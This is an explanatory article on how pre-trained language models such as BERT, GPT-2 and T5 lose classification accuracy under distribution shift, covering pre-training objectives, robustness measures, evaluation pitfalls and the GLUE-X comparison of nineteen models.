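# Out-of-Distribution Accuracy Loss in Pre-trained Language Models, and Whether Generative or Discriminative Models Classify Text More Robustly

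## Pre-trained language models, text classifiers and distribution shift

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Since about 2018, most people who build one have started with a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict words by training on a very large amount of unlabelled text. They then train it further on labelled examples of their own task. The resulting classifier is usually accurate on new text from the same source as the labelled examples, but it is usually less accurate, slightly or substantially, on text from other sources.

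In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different source, period, style or mix of groups, with the same labels. Researchers have long suspected that generative models, which in some sense model the text itself, lose less accuracy out of distribution than discriminative models, which only model how to tell the labels apart. This is hard to test, partly because "generative" has at least three meanings in this literature.

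Much of the evidence concerns BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2, T5 and BART, which were released between 2018 and 2020 and are small by the standards of 2026. Small models are still useful, however. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to choose the most economical model that performs well on a benchmark made for their own task, and they note that BERT tends to excel at classification.

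### From a review to a label

One text classification task is deciding whether a short film review, such as "The plot drags. The acting is superb," is positive or negative. SST-2 is a standard collection of film reviews with these two labels.

Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Common words have a token each, while a rarer word such as "unwatchable" might be split into "un", "watch" and "able". If all its words are in the vocabulary, the review becomes nine tokens, including the two full stops. BERT also adds a special classification token at the front.

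Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base-size BERT, adjusted for the token's position. The vectors pass through twelve layers of a Transformer, the network design used by all the models discussed here. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "drags" comes to include the information that the plot is what drags. After the last layer, the vector at the classification token summarizes the whole review.

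What remains is the classification head, a single layer that turns the summary into a label. It multiplies the summary vector C by a matrix W, which has one row of 768 numbers for each label. That gives one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y|x) = softmax(CWᵀ)

Here x is the text and y is the label. If "positive" scored 2.0 and "negative" scored −0.5, their probabilities would be about 0.92 and 0.08, and the classifier would answer "positive". With two labels, the head has 1,536 parameters, while the rest of the model has about 110 million. Almost all of the classifier's parameters therefore start at their pre-trained values, which is one reason to think the pre-training task might affect robustness.

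### Pre-training objectives

The pre-training objective is the task on which a model first trains with unlabelled text. No person has to supply answers, because the original text contains them. The same review looks like this under the main objectives:

| Model | Input | Output the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa | The plot drags. The acting is ___. | "superb" for the blank |
| ELECTRA | The plot drags. The acting is awful. | "replaced" for "awful", "original" for every other token |
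| GPT-2 | The plot drags. The acting is | "superb", and likewise the next token at every earlier point |
| T5 | The plot drags. The (gap 1) superb. | (gap 1) "acting is" (end) |
| BART | The (gap) superb. The plot drags. | the full review, in its original order |

Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT to predict a random 15% of the tokens in a text, using the words on both sides. They replaced each chosen token with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and otherwise left it unchanged. They did not always use the mask symbol because it never occurs in fine-tuning, and training only on masks would create a mismatch between the two stages. They also trained BERT to tell whether one passage followed another in the source.

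*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's masked-word objective and dropped its second task. It masked different words each time the model saw a text, and trained for longer, on 160 GB of text instead of BERT's 16 GB. On SST-2, the large BERT reaches 93.2% accuracy and the large RoBERTa 96.4%, according to figures in *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Both models use the masked-word objective, so the difference must come from the other changes. Models with different objectives generally also differ in data, training time and architecture, so a difference in their accuracy cannot safely be attributed to the objective alone.

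*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) replaces some words in the input instead of masking them. A small masked-word model proposes plausible substitutes, and the main model predicts whether each token is the original. If the small model proposes the correct word, that word counts as original. The small model is discarded after pre-training. The main model learns from every token, whereas BERT learns only from the 15% it has to predict, and ELECTRA matched RoBERTa's performance with less than a quarter of its computation.

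GPT-2 has the simplest objective, predicting the next word from all the words before it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Because GPT-2 predicts from left to right, the vector for "acting" can depend on "The plot drags" but not on any words after "acting".

T5 and BART each have an encoder that processes the whole corrupted text and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which outputs only the missing pieces, each after a marker for its gap. This keeps the outputs short and reduces the computation needed for training. BART reconstructs the whole text, and because each gap can stand for any number of tokens, including none, it must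 also predict how many are missing. Lewis and colleagues also shuffled the sentences in BART's training text.

Raffel and colleagues also trained one encoder-decoder design with both kinds of objective, restoring corrupted text and continuing text. After fine-tuning, the version trained to restore text averaged 83.28 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes SST-2, and the version trained to continue text averaged 79.56. These scores measure ordinary test accuracy, with no shift in the data. They still complicate comparisons of robustness, because models with different objectives may start from different levels of ID accuracy.

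### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples. For BERT, the engineer attaches a head with random starting values and runs the labelled reviews through the model. An optimiser then adjusts all the parameters, in both BERT and the head, to raise the probability of the correct labels. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for each GLUE task, and reported that any of their results could be repeated in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors. RoBERTa and ELECTRA are fine-tuned in the same way.

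A left-to-right model needs its classification head in a different place. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced the first GPT and attached a linear layer to the vector of the last token, the only position that can attend to the whole review. GPT-2 is a larger version of the same design and can take a head in the same place. BART's decoder also runs from left to right, so Lewis and colleagues feed the review into both the encoder and the decoder, add an extra token at the end and put the head there.

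T5 needs no classification head. Raffel and colleagues put a short prefix naming the task before the text and trained the model to write the label as a word, here "positive" or "negative". An output that matched no label, such as "hamburger", would have counted as wrong, but they never saw one from a trained model. In-context learning replaces fine-tuning with instructions or examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI reported early signs of this ability in GPT-2, though it performed well below the specialised systems of the time.

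### Three meanings of "generative"

"Generative" can describe a classifier's pre-training, meaning that the model learned by producing text. It can also describe the model's adaptation, meaning that it writes its answer as text instead of using a classification head. In the strict sense, the term describes the decision rule. A generative classifier in this sense models p(x|y), the probability of the text given the label, and picks a label by Bayes' rule, whereas a discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text.

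These properties come apart in practice:

| Model as used | Pre-training | Form of the answer | Probability behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA with a head | discriminative | head | label given text |
| BERT with a head | disputed | head | label given text |
| GPT-2 with a head | generative | head | label given text |
| T5 writing a label word | generative | text | label given text |
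| GPT-2 scoring the review under each label | generative | a score for the text | text given label |

GPT-2 with a classification head causes the most confusion because its pre-training is generative but its decision rule is discriminative, like BERT's. Radford and colleagues describe this combination in the abstract of the first GPT paper as "generative pre-training" followed by "discriminative fine-tuning". If GPT-2 with a head turns out more robust than BERT with a head, that may be evidence about pre-training on the next word, but it is not evidence about classifiers that use p(x|y). T5 is also easy to misread because it generates its answer, but that answer is a label predicted from the text, so its decision rule is discriminative too.

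The training loss does not determine whether a classifier is generative or discriminative either. When Radford and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, they kept next-word prediction as a side task at half weight, so training raised log p(y|x) + 0.5 log p(x). At full weight, that sum would be the log of the joint probability of text and label, which a generative classifier learns, but the trained model would still classify by p(y|x), as a discriminative classifier does.

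Researchers disagree about whether to call BERT generative, even when they use the word in the same sense. Clark and colleagues call its masked-word objective generative because the network has to supply the missing words, and they contrast it with their own discriminative objective. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, call BERT's objective pseudo-generative because predicting masked tokens from their neighbours only approximates a probability for the whole text. They also apply "pseudo-generative" to a left-to-right model that reads the review first and then predicts the label. Stoltz and colleagues hold that BERT is not technically generative because it outputs a set of vectors rather than a next word. Anyone who classifies models by their output head will list BERT as discriminative, as Kasa and colleagues do when they discuss classifiers built on its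 classification token. So when a paper reports that "generative models" did better or worse, the reader has to look up which models those were and what the experimenters did with them.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a classifier is used on data from a different probability distribution than its training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a change in the inputs, p(x), from a change in how common the labels are, p(y).

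Domain shift is a change in the source, genre or subject of the text. Moving from film reviews to phone reviews is one example. "The battery died after two days" is a negative phone review, but film reviews seldom mention batteries. Li and colleagues cite a smaller shift, from the expert-written reviews in SST to the longer reviews that ordinary viewers post on the film site IMDb.

A distribution can shift over time within a single source. "Honestly, this film was mid" is a complaint in current slang, but the training data of a classifier trained on reviews from 2005 would have contained "mid" mostly as part of other words. Both the word's frequency and its relation to the label have changed, so the distinction between shifts in p(x) and shifts in p(y) does not quite cover this case.

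In subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. For example, horror films might make up 2% of the training reviews and half of the test reviews. "I couldn't sleep for a week" is praise for a horror film but probably not for a comedy, so a classifier that misreads such praise would lose little accuracy on the training data and much more on the test data. The groups can also be groups of people. Li and colleagues mention a study of toxic-comment classifiers in which accuracy was worst on harmless comments associated with the Black population. They treat subpopulations and genres as two forms of natural domain shift, though the distinction is loose.

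Label shift is a change in how common each label is. Half the training reviews may be positive, but perhaps only one in ten is positive in the week after a notorious flop opens. A review that says "I have never seen a film like it" could be positive or negative in the training data, but is very likely negative that week. A classifier that still assumes positive and negative reviews are equally common will misclassify too many such reviews.

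Corrupted wording is damage to the text that doesn't change its label, as in "The actign is suprb". Kasa and colleagues imitate scanning errors and cut-off reviews by deleting random tokens or swapping in random ones. Adversarial tests are harsher because a program searches for edits that make the classifier fail. Li and colleagues note that a few changed letters, such as "plcae" for "place", hardly affect a human reader but can reverse a model's prediction. Results from random damage and adversarial search are not comparable, even when both alter the same number of words.

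Some test sets alter the wording so that the label changes too. Li and colleagues describe one in which annotators edited IMDb reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, keeping most of the original text. For example, "The acting is superb" might become "The acting is dreadful". The test set is meant to catch classifiers that rely on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under distribution shift.

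Real test sets seldom isolate one kind of shift. Going from SST-2 to IMDb changes who wrote the reviews and how long they are, and possibly which years and which films they cover. A drop in accuracy between the two could be due to any of these changes.

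## How loss of accuracy under distribution shift is measured

A classifier trained on SST-2 might label 90% of unseen SST-2 reviews correctly, but 77% of IMDb reviews. Researchers usually compute both figures in the same way, and Li and colleagues list accuracy and other ordinary in-distribution metrics as the standard ones for tests of domain shift. Researchers agree less on how to combine the two figures, and the choice can change which of two models counts as more robust.

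### Four measures

The absolute gap is the number of percentage points lost:

absolute gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

Relative decay expresses the same loss as a share of the starting accuracy:

relative decay = (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy) / ID accuracy

Effective robustness compares a model with other models of the same ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it for a model f as

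ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model whose ID accuracy is x. To get β, they plotted many ordinary models and fitted a line through them.

The measures disagree in this invented case, where the line through the other models is OOD = 1.2 × ID − 30, in percentage points.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
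| ID accuracy | 90 | 80 | A |
| OOD accuracy | 77 | 67 | A |
| Absolute gap | 13 | 13 | tie |
| Relative decay | 14.4% | 16.3% | A |
| OOD accuracy expected from the line | 78 | 66 | |
| Effective robustness | −1 | +1 | B |

A has the lower relative decay only because its 13-point drop is divided by a higher starting accuracy. A's error rate more than doubles, from 10% to 23%, while B's rises by about two thirds, from 20% to 33%. Relative decay also does not account for chance accuracy. On a balanced task with two labels, a model that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy is no better than random guessing, but its relative decay is only 44%.

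Effective robustness is the right measure of whether a change to a model did more than raise its accuracy in general. It is a poor guide to which model to use, since A still labels ten more OOD reviews in every hundred correctly. Taori and colleagues found this problem in image classifiers trained to resist adversarial edits. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method improve both effective robustness and plain OOD accuracy. With 1,000 test reviews, sampling error also gives each OOD accuracy in the table a 95% margin of nearly three points either way, so scores of +1 and −1 would be weak evidence that two models differ in effective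 robustness.

Worst-group accuracy is for subpopulation shift:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on any group g

CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, is the usual text dataset for measuring worst-group accuracy. Each group combines a label and a topic, such as harmless comments that mention Christians. In a test set of 1,000 comments with 50 in that group, a classifier that correctly labels 52% of those 50 and 92% of every other group has an overall accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 52%. The measure depends on researchers choosing the right groups, and it is noisy when groups are small (here one comment changes it by two percentage points). Giving rare labels more weight in training can also raise it for any kind of classifier.

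Under all four measures, a hard test can be mistaken for a weak model. Taori and colleagues had some protection against this, because people label the original ImageNet photographs and one of the shifted sets about equally well. Text researchers often lack such a check, and in *GLUE-X*, a benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), human annotators scored lower on the OOD sets too. *Measuring the Robustness of Natural Language Processing Models to Domain Shifts* recommends reporting both Source Drop, which is the usual gap, and Target Drop, which compares the model's OOD accuracy with that of a model trained on the new domain. If a classifier trained on film reviews gets 77% on phone reviews, and one trained on phone reviews gets 79%, the Target Drop is only 2 points, so most of the 13-point gap comes from phone reviews being harder to classify.

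### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

To fit the line, researchers train many models on the same data, varying the architecture, the settings and the amount of training. They measure each model's accuracy on an ID and an OOD test set and plot the two scores as one point. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to the 78 models in their collection that were trained in the ordinary way, so that models designed for robustness could not shift the baseline.

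They also transformed both axes before fitting. A straight line in plain percentages cannot hold everywhere, because the line in the example predicts an OOD accuracy below zero for any model with less than 25% ID accuracy. A gain of one percentage point also removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 61% removes one error in forty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half. The logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, both map the range from 0 to 1 onto the entire number line and spread out the values near the ends.

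A straight line on these axes is a curve in ordinary percentages, and that affects the absolute gap. Take the invented line probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.3:

| ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.6% | 12.4 points |
| 90% | 80.3% | 9.7 points |
| 99% | 96.4% | 2.6 points |

Every model on this line has an effective robustness of zero, but both the gap and the relative decay shrink as the models improve. So when a larger model loses less accuracy than a smaller one, it may just be further along the same line.

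Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well. On four shifted test sets, a line fitted to the two accuracies had an r² between 0.83 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. Most techniques meant to increase robustness left models on this line, with no more OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this did not always help. One model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

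*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as recognising land use from satellite images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on new photographs of the same kinds of object, the r² was above 0.99. Changing the model's settings, the training time or the number of training examples moved models along the line but not off it. One exception was Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from an unseen hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy on this task had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

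Miller and colleagues also give a simple theory in which the probit is the natural scale. Each input is a point in a space with d dimensions. Inputs with one label scatter around a centre μ and those with the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit accuracy of exactly θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift move the centre to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to cσ. Substituting these gives

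probit(OOD) = (a/c) × probit(ID) + (b/(cσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope a/c, whatever their accuracy.

The argument requires that θ be independent of Δ, and pre-training can break that condition. Miller and colleagues point out that pre-training data may contain information about the shift, which could place a pre-trained model above the line. In their experiments, models pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the line for satellite images but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that pre-trained image models rise above the line partway through fine-tuning and return to it by the end.

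Differences in pre-training data can also make effective robustness misleading. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, looked exceptionally robust when researchers controlled only for ImageNet accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) re-evaluated CLIP with a method that accounted for the models' different training data, and the advantage disappeared. Language models likely have the same problem. RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more text than BERT, so a phone review that is very different from SST-2 may still resemble text in its pre-training data.

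### Evidence from text, and inverse correlations

Most of this evidence comes from images. Researchers seldom have hundreds of comparable text models, so in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead fine-tuned each pre-trained model on training sets of different sizes. This gave each model a range of ID accuracies. They interpolated between the results so that they could compare two models' OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy, even when no measured pair matched exactly.

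Among BERT models of five sizes, the larger ones were more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but size made almost no difference in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When sentiment models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, however, the larger ones had higher ID accuracy but no better OOD accuracy, so their effective robustness was lower. Liu, Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the greater length of IMDb reviews, which the larger models handled no better than the smaller ones.

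Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between ID and OOD scores on most of the tasks in GLUE-X. They report an inverse correlation on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, but this seems to be a mistake. The ID and OOD scores they print for nineteen models on MRPC have a positive correlation of about 0.6, and in their appendix they describe the relation as extremely weak rather than inverse.

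Other work gives better evidence that ID and OOD accuracy can be inversely correlated. If reviews mentioning a film's budget are mostly negative in the training data but mostly positive on another site, then the more a classifier relies on the word "budget", the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for linear regression, where adding a shortcut feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature's relation to the label changes enough.

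They then looked for the effect in six datasets and found it to some extent in five, two of which contain text. In one experiment they fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small BERT, to sort scientific abstracts into 172 categories, and tested it on abstracts from a different period. They used several training methods with ten random seeds each, and measured accuracy after every epoch (pass through the training data). ID and OOD accuracy typically peaked at different epochs, and methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. On CivilComments, ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy also peaked at different epochs. That trade-off nearly vanished when they froze BERT-tiny and trained only a linear classifier on top.

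Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how they chose their models. Training every model for the same number of epochs, or keeping only the version with the best ID accuracy, puts all the points in a narrow vertical strip of the plot. In their own Camelyon17 results, an inverse pattern became a vertical line once they kept only the models trained for ten epochs.

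These findings are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues, because a positive trend across models of very different quality can coexist with a small trade-off among the best ones. Teney and colleagues found both in a dataset of yearbook portraits. They suggest that mild shifts produce the familiar linear trend and that inverse patterns appear as shifts become more severe, though they call this ordering informal. Their text experiments used only one very small model, so they show that the trade-off can occur in text but provide little evidence of how common it is in larger language models.

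Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed, in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can also make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. This matters for text because labels are often debatable. The relationship between the two accuracies may also depend on the kind of classifier. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found different trends for generative and discriminative classifiers on CivilComments.

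### What makes a comparison unsafe

OOD accuracy from a single fine-tuning run can be unrepresentative, because the random seed affects the head's starting values and the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large inference dataset, varying only these two things. ID accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

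This type belongs to the broader category of sentence pairs that share their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on that category ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If two laboratories each fine-tuned one BERT, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, even though the models were supposed to be identical. If each laboratory averaged ten runs, it would be about 5 points. The other five categories of HANS were much more consistent, so this much variation is probably near the upper end of what to expect. Still, McCoy and colleagues could not have used ID accuracy to tell the good runs from the bad ones. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the two kinds of run were in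 separate basins, or low regions, of the training loss.

Seeds affect ordinary test scores too, and some models are less stable than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. For BERT-base, most of this came from the limited size of the test set, and the estimated deviation on unlimited test data was 0.21 points. For BERT-large that estimate was 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

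**Choosing the model with OOD data.** If researchers decide when to stop training and which settings to keep by picking whatever scores best on the OOD test set, the reported accuracy will be too high. In the HANS category just described, picking the best of the 100 runs would give 55%, almost twice the average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it states how to select the model. When they compared such methods under the same conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any of them.

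Li, Kumar and Pathak select models using only ID validation data because, they argue, engineers seldom know in advance which shift they will face. This gives a fair estimate of the OOD accuracy such an engineer would get. But if Teney and colleagues are right, it can discard the most robust models before anyone tests them. Researchers who want to measure how robust a kind of model can be should therefore report results from throughout training, or select models on a separate OOD set not used in the final test.

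Pre-training can also leak information about the test set. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pre-trained weights. IMDb reviews have been on the web for years, and Yang and colleagues warn that GPT-3 may have been trained on the GLUE-X test data.

**Test sets chosen for their difficulty.** Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, judged that the shifts in earlier studies were often too easy, and built a harder benchmark called BOSS. They chose its OOD sets partly because a baseline model did much worse on them, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to separate good models from bad ones, but the average gap on BOSS is therefore not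 an estimate of the loss on a typical new source of text. Choosing test sets this way could also distort comparisons between models. When Taori and colleagues tested models on photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified, models less accurate than that network scored near chance, and accuracy rose steeply among the better ones.

GLUE-X averages accuracy with other metrics, including the Matthews correlation for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Chance performance is zero on the Matthews correlation but 50% accuracy on a balanced two-label task, so the same loss of skill produces a much larger relative decay in the Matthews correlation. ELECTRA-large's relative decay is 16.3% with CoLA in the average and 12.5% without it. Yang and colleagues also list an absolute gap of 11.49 points for GPT-3.5, equivalent to a relative decay of 14.7%, in the same column as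 a relative decay for ELECTRA-large.

Labels can change meaning between the original dataset and the OOD test. MNLI has three labels (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither), but HANS has only two, so McCoy and colleagues counted "contradicts" and "neither" together as "does not follow". This conversion is sensible, but it makes the difference between the two accuracies hard to interpret, because random guessing gets about 33% on three balanced labels and 50% on two. The conversion is more doubtful for CoLA, whose OOD test in GLUE-X comes from school English exams. One of the test's ungrammatical examples is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't.", which some linguists would call a contradiction and not a grammatical error. A model that accepts it is scored as less robust, though it may only have learned a different definition of the label.

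## The GLUE-X comparison of nineteen fine-tuned models

GLUE-X compares generative and discriminative pre-trained models under the same conditions. In the version published in 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned nineteen models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on text from other sources, where scores fell by 20.05% on average. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between generative and discriminative models, but they don't report a statistical test of this. A rough test on the scores, which they publish in full, also shows no significant difference, though it could easily miss a real difference of one or two percentage points.

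All nineteen models predict the label from the text, so the comparison is about pre-training and not about classifiers that use p(x|y).

### Tasks, test sets and training

| Task | What the model decides | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive or negative | reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | school English exams |
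| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | other genres from MNLI; SNLI and SICK, which consist mostly of image captions |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | SciTail, made from science questions; HANS |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | NewsQA, questions about news articles |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases | QQP; pairs of tweets |
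| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | MRPC; pairs of tweets |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | SICK |

Yang and colleagues count fifteen OOD datasets in the paper but fourteen in their code repository. The table contains fourteen different collections, or fifteen if SICK's similarity and inference labels count separately.

For each task, Yang and colleagues trained each model on one GLUE dataset, with no data from the other sources. They tried various learning rates and batch sizes, chose the version that did best on ID data, and tested it on the OOD sets. The ID scores come from GLUE's public validation sets, which they apparently also used to choose the best version, so these scores, and therefore the decays, are probably a little too high. This matters most for RTE, whose validation set has only 277 pairs.

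The project took more than 10,000 GPU hours. Yang and colleagues report one score for each model and task, with no spread over random seeds, so readers can't tell a good model from a lucky run. ELECTRA-base's run on SST-2 looks unlucky. It scored 91.51 on ID data, barely above the 91.28 of ELECTRA-small, which has an eighth as many parameters.

The choice of test sets also strongly affected the results. In an earlier draft, Yang and colleagues used RTE, MRPC and QQP as OOD tests for one another, and HANS as a test for all three. But recognising a paraphrase is a different task from recognising that one sentence follows from another. "The dog is small and black" implies "The dog is black" but does not mean the same. For the published version they replaced most of these tests and added the Flipkart reviews. ELECTRA-large's OOD score on MRPC rose from 53.61 to 69.96. The mean decay of the nineteen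 models had been 24.5% in the draft, so the new tests removed nearly a fifth of the measured loss, while the models' ID scores stayed the same. The ranking also changed, with GPT-2 going from the fourteenth-lowest decay to the highest and BERT-large from the eighteenth-lowest to the fourteenth.

### The scores

The next table lists the average scores over the eight tasks. The "Class" column uses the labels that Yang and colleagues appear to use in their plots, where every model is either discriminative or generative. In their text, they list ELECTRA as both and put ALBERT and DistilBERT, two compact relatives of BERT, in a separate "cost-efficient" group. XLNet is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each word from the ones before it, but it does so in a shuffled order.

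| Model | Class | Parameters (millions) | ID score | OOD score | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | discriminative | 334 | 89.18 | 74.62 | 16.33% |
| T5-large | generative | 738 | 87.70 | 72.81 | 16.98% |
| RoBERTa-large | discriminative | 355 | 87.83 | 71.62 | 18.46% |
| BART-large | generative | 406 | 87.05 | 70.38 | 19.15% |
| T5-base | generative | 223 | 85.92 | 70.05 | 18.47% |
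| XLNet-large | discriminative | 360 | 86.75 | 69.69 | 19.67% |
| RoBERTa-base | discriminative | 125 | 85.27 | 68.73 | 19.40% |
| ELECTRA-base | discriminative | 109 | 85.92 | 67.78 | 21.11% |
| GPT-2-large | generative | 774 | 83.57 | 66.46 | 20.47% |
| BART-base | generative | 139 | 83.04 | 65.89 | 20.65% |
| BERT-large | discriminative | 335 | 83.26 | 65.80 | 20.97% |
| T5-small | generative | 61 | 80.35 | 65.43 | 18.57% |
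| ALBERT-base | discriminative | 12 | 82.58 | 65.30 | 20.93% |
| ELECTRA-small | discriminative | 13 | 81.50 | 65.06 | 20.17% |
| GPT-2-medium | generative | 355 | 81.84 | 65.03 | 20.54% |
| XLNet-base | discriminative | 117 | 82.26 | 64.57 | 21.50% |
| BERT-base | discriminative | 109 | 82.08 | 64.10 | 21.91% |
| DistilBERT-base | discriminative | 66 | 80.21 | 61.94 | 22.78% |
| GPT-2 | generative | 124 | 79.30 | 61.16 | 22.88% |

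Models with higher ID scores generally have higher OOD scores (correlation 0.96), and each extra ID point goes with about 1.2 extra OOD points. They also tend to have lower relative decay. The ID score alone accounts for about 58% of the variation in decay among the nineteen models.

No model is best at everything. ELECTRA-large has the highest OOD score on four tasks, T5-large on three and XLNet-large on one.

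Yang and colleagues argue that the type of model matters more than its size. Some of their results support this. GPT-2-large is the biggest model in the table, yet ELECTRA-base does better out of distribution with a seventh of the parameters. ALBERT-base has only 12 million parameters and still beats BERT-base. The three sizes of T5 also have similar decays, from 17.0% to 18.6%. But the decays of the three ELECTRA sizes range from 16.3% to 21.1%, which is nearly three quarters of the range of the whole table.

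### Which tasks account for the loss

The average of 20.05% includes tasks on which the models lose almost nothing and one on which they lose most of their score. The next table shows this variation for the models with the lowest and highest decay, along with the scores of the human annotators Yang and colleagues recruited.

| Task | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | ELECTRA-large, decay | GPT-2, decay | Humans, OOD |
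|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.7% | 9.3% | 92.36 |
| STS-B | 88.06 | 81.14 | 7.9% | 19.5% | 80.28 |
| RTE | 88.45 | 78.74 | 11.0% | 12.6% | 86.53 |
| MNLI | 89.29 | 76.94 | 13.8% | 15.7% | 84.13 |
| QQP | 89.84 | 77.24 | 14.0% | 26.9% | 78.46 |
| QNLI | 93.65 | 80.44 | 14.1% | 13.9% | 81.10 |
| MRPC | 92.60 | 69.96 | 24.4% | 30.3% | 79.31 |
| CoLA | 74.33 | 37.85 | 49.1% | 78.4% | 58.98 |

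CoLA accounts for 31% of the points that ELECTRA-large loses, and MRPC for another 19%. CoLA's metric and labels make its decay hard to compare with decay on the other tasks. Without CoLA, ELECTRA-large's decay is 12.5%, and the mean for all nineteen models is 15.4%.

Sentiment classification is at the other extreme. All seven large models lose fewer than three points when they move from SST-2 to the four other sources of reviews, and seven of the nineteen models score higher on those sources than the human annotators do. A model trained on film reviews will therefore probably lose much less than 20% on product reviews, at least if they are as clear-cut as these, but a model that identifies paraphrases will probably lose more than 20%.

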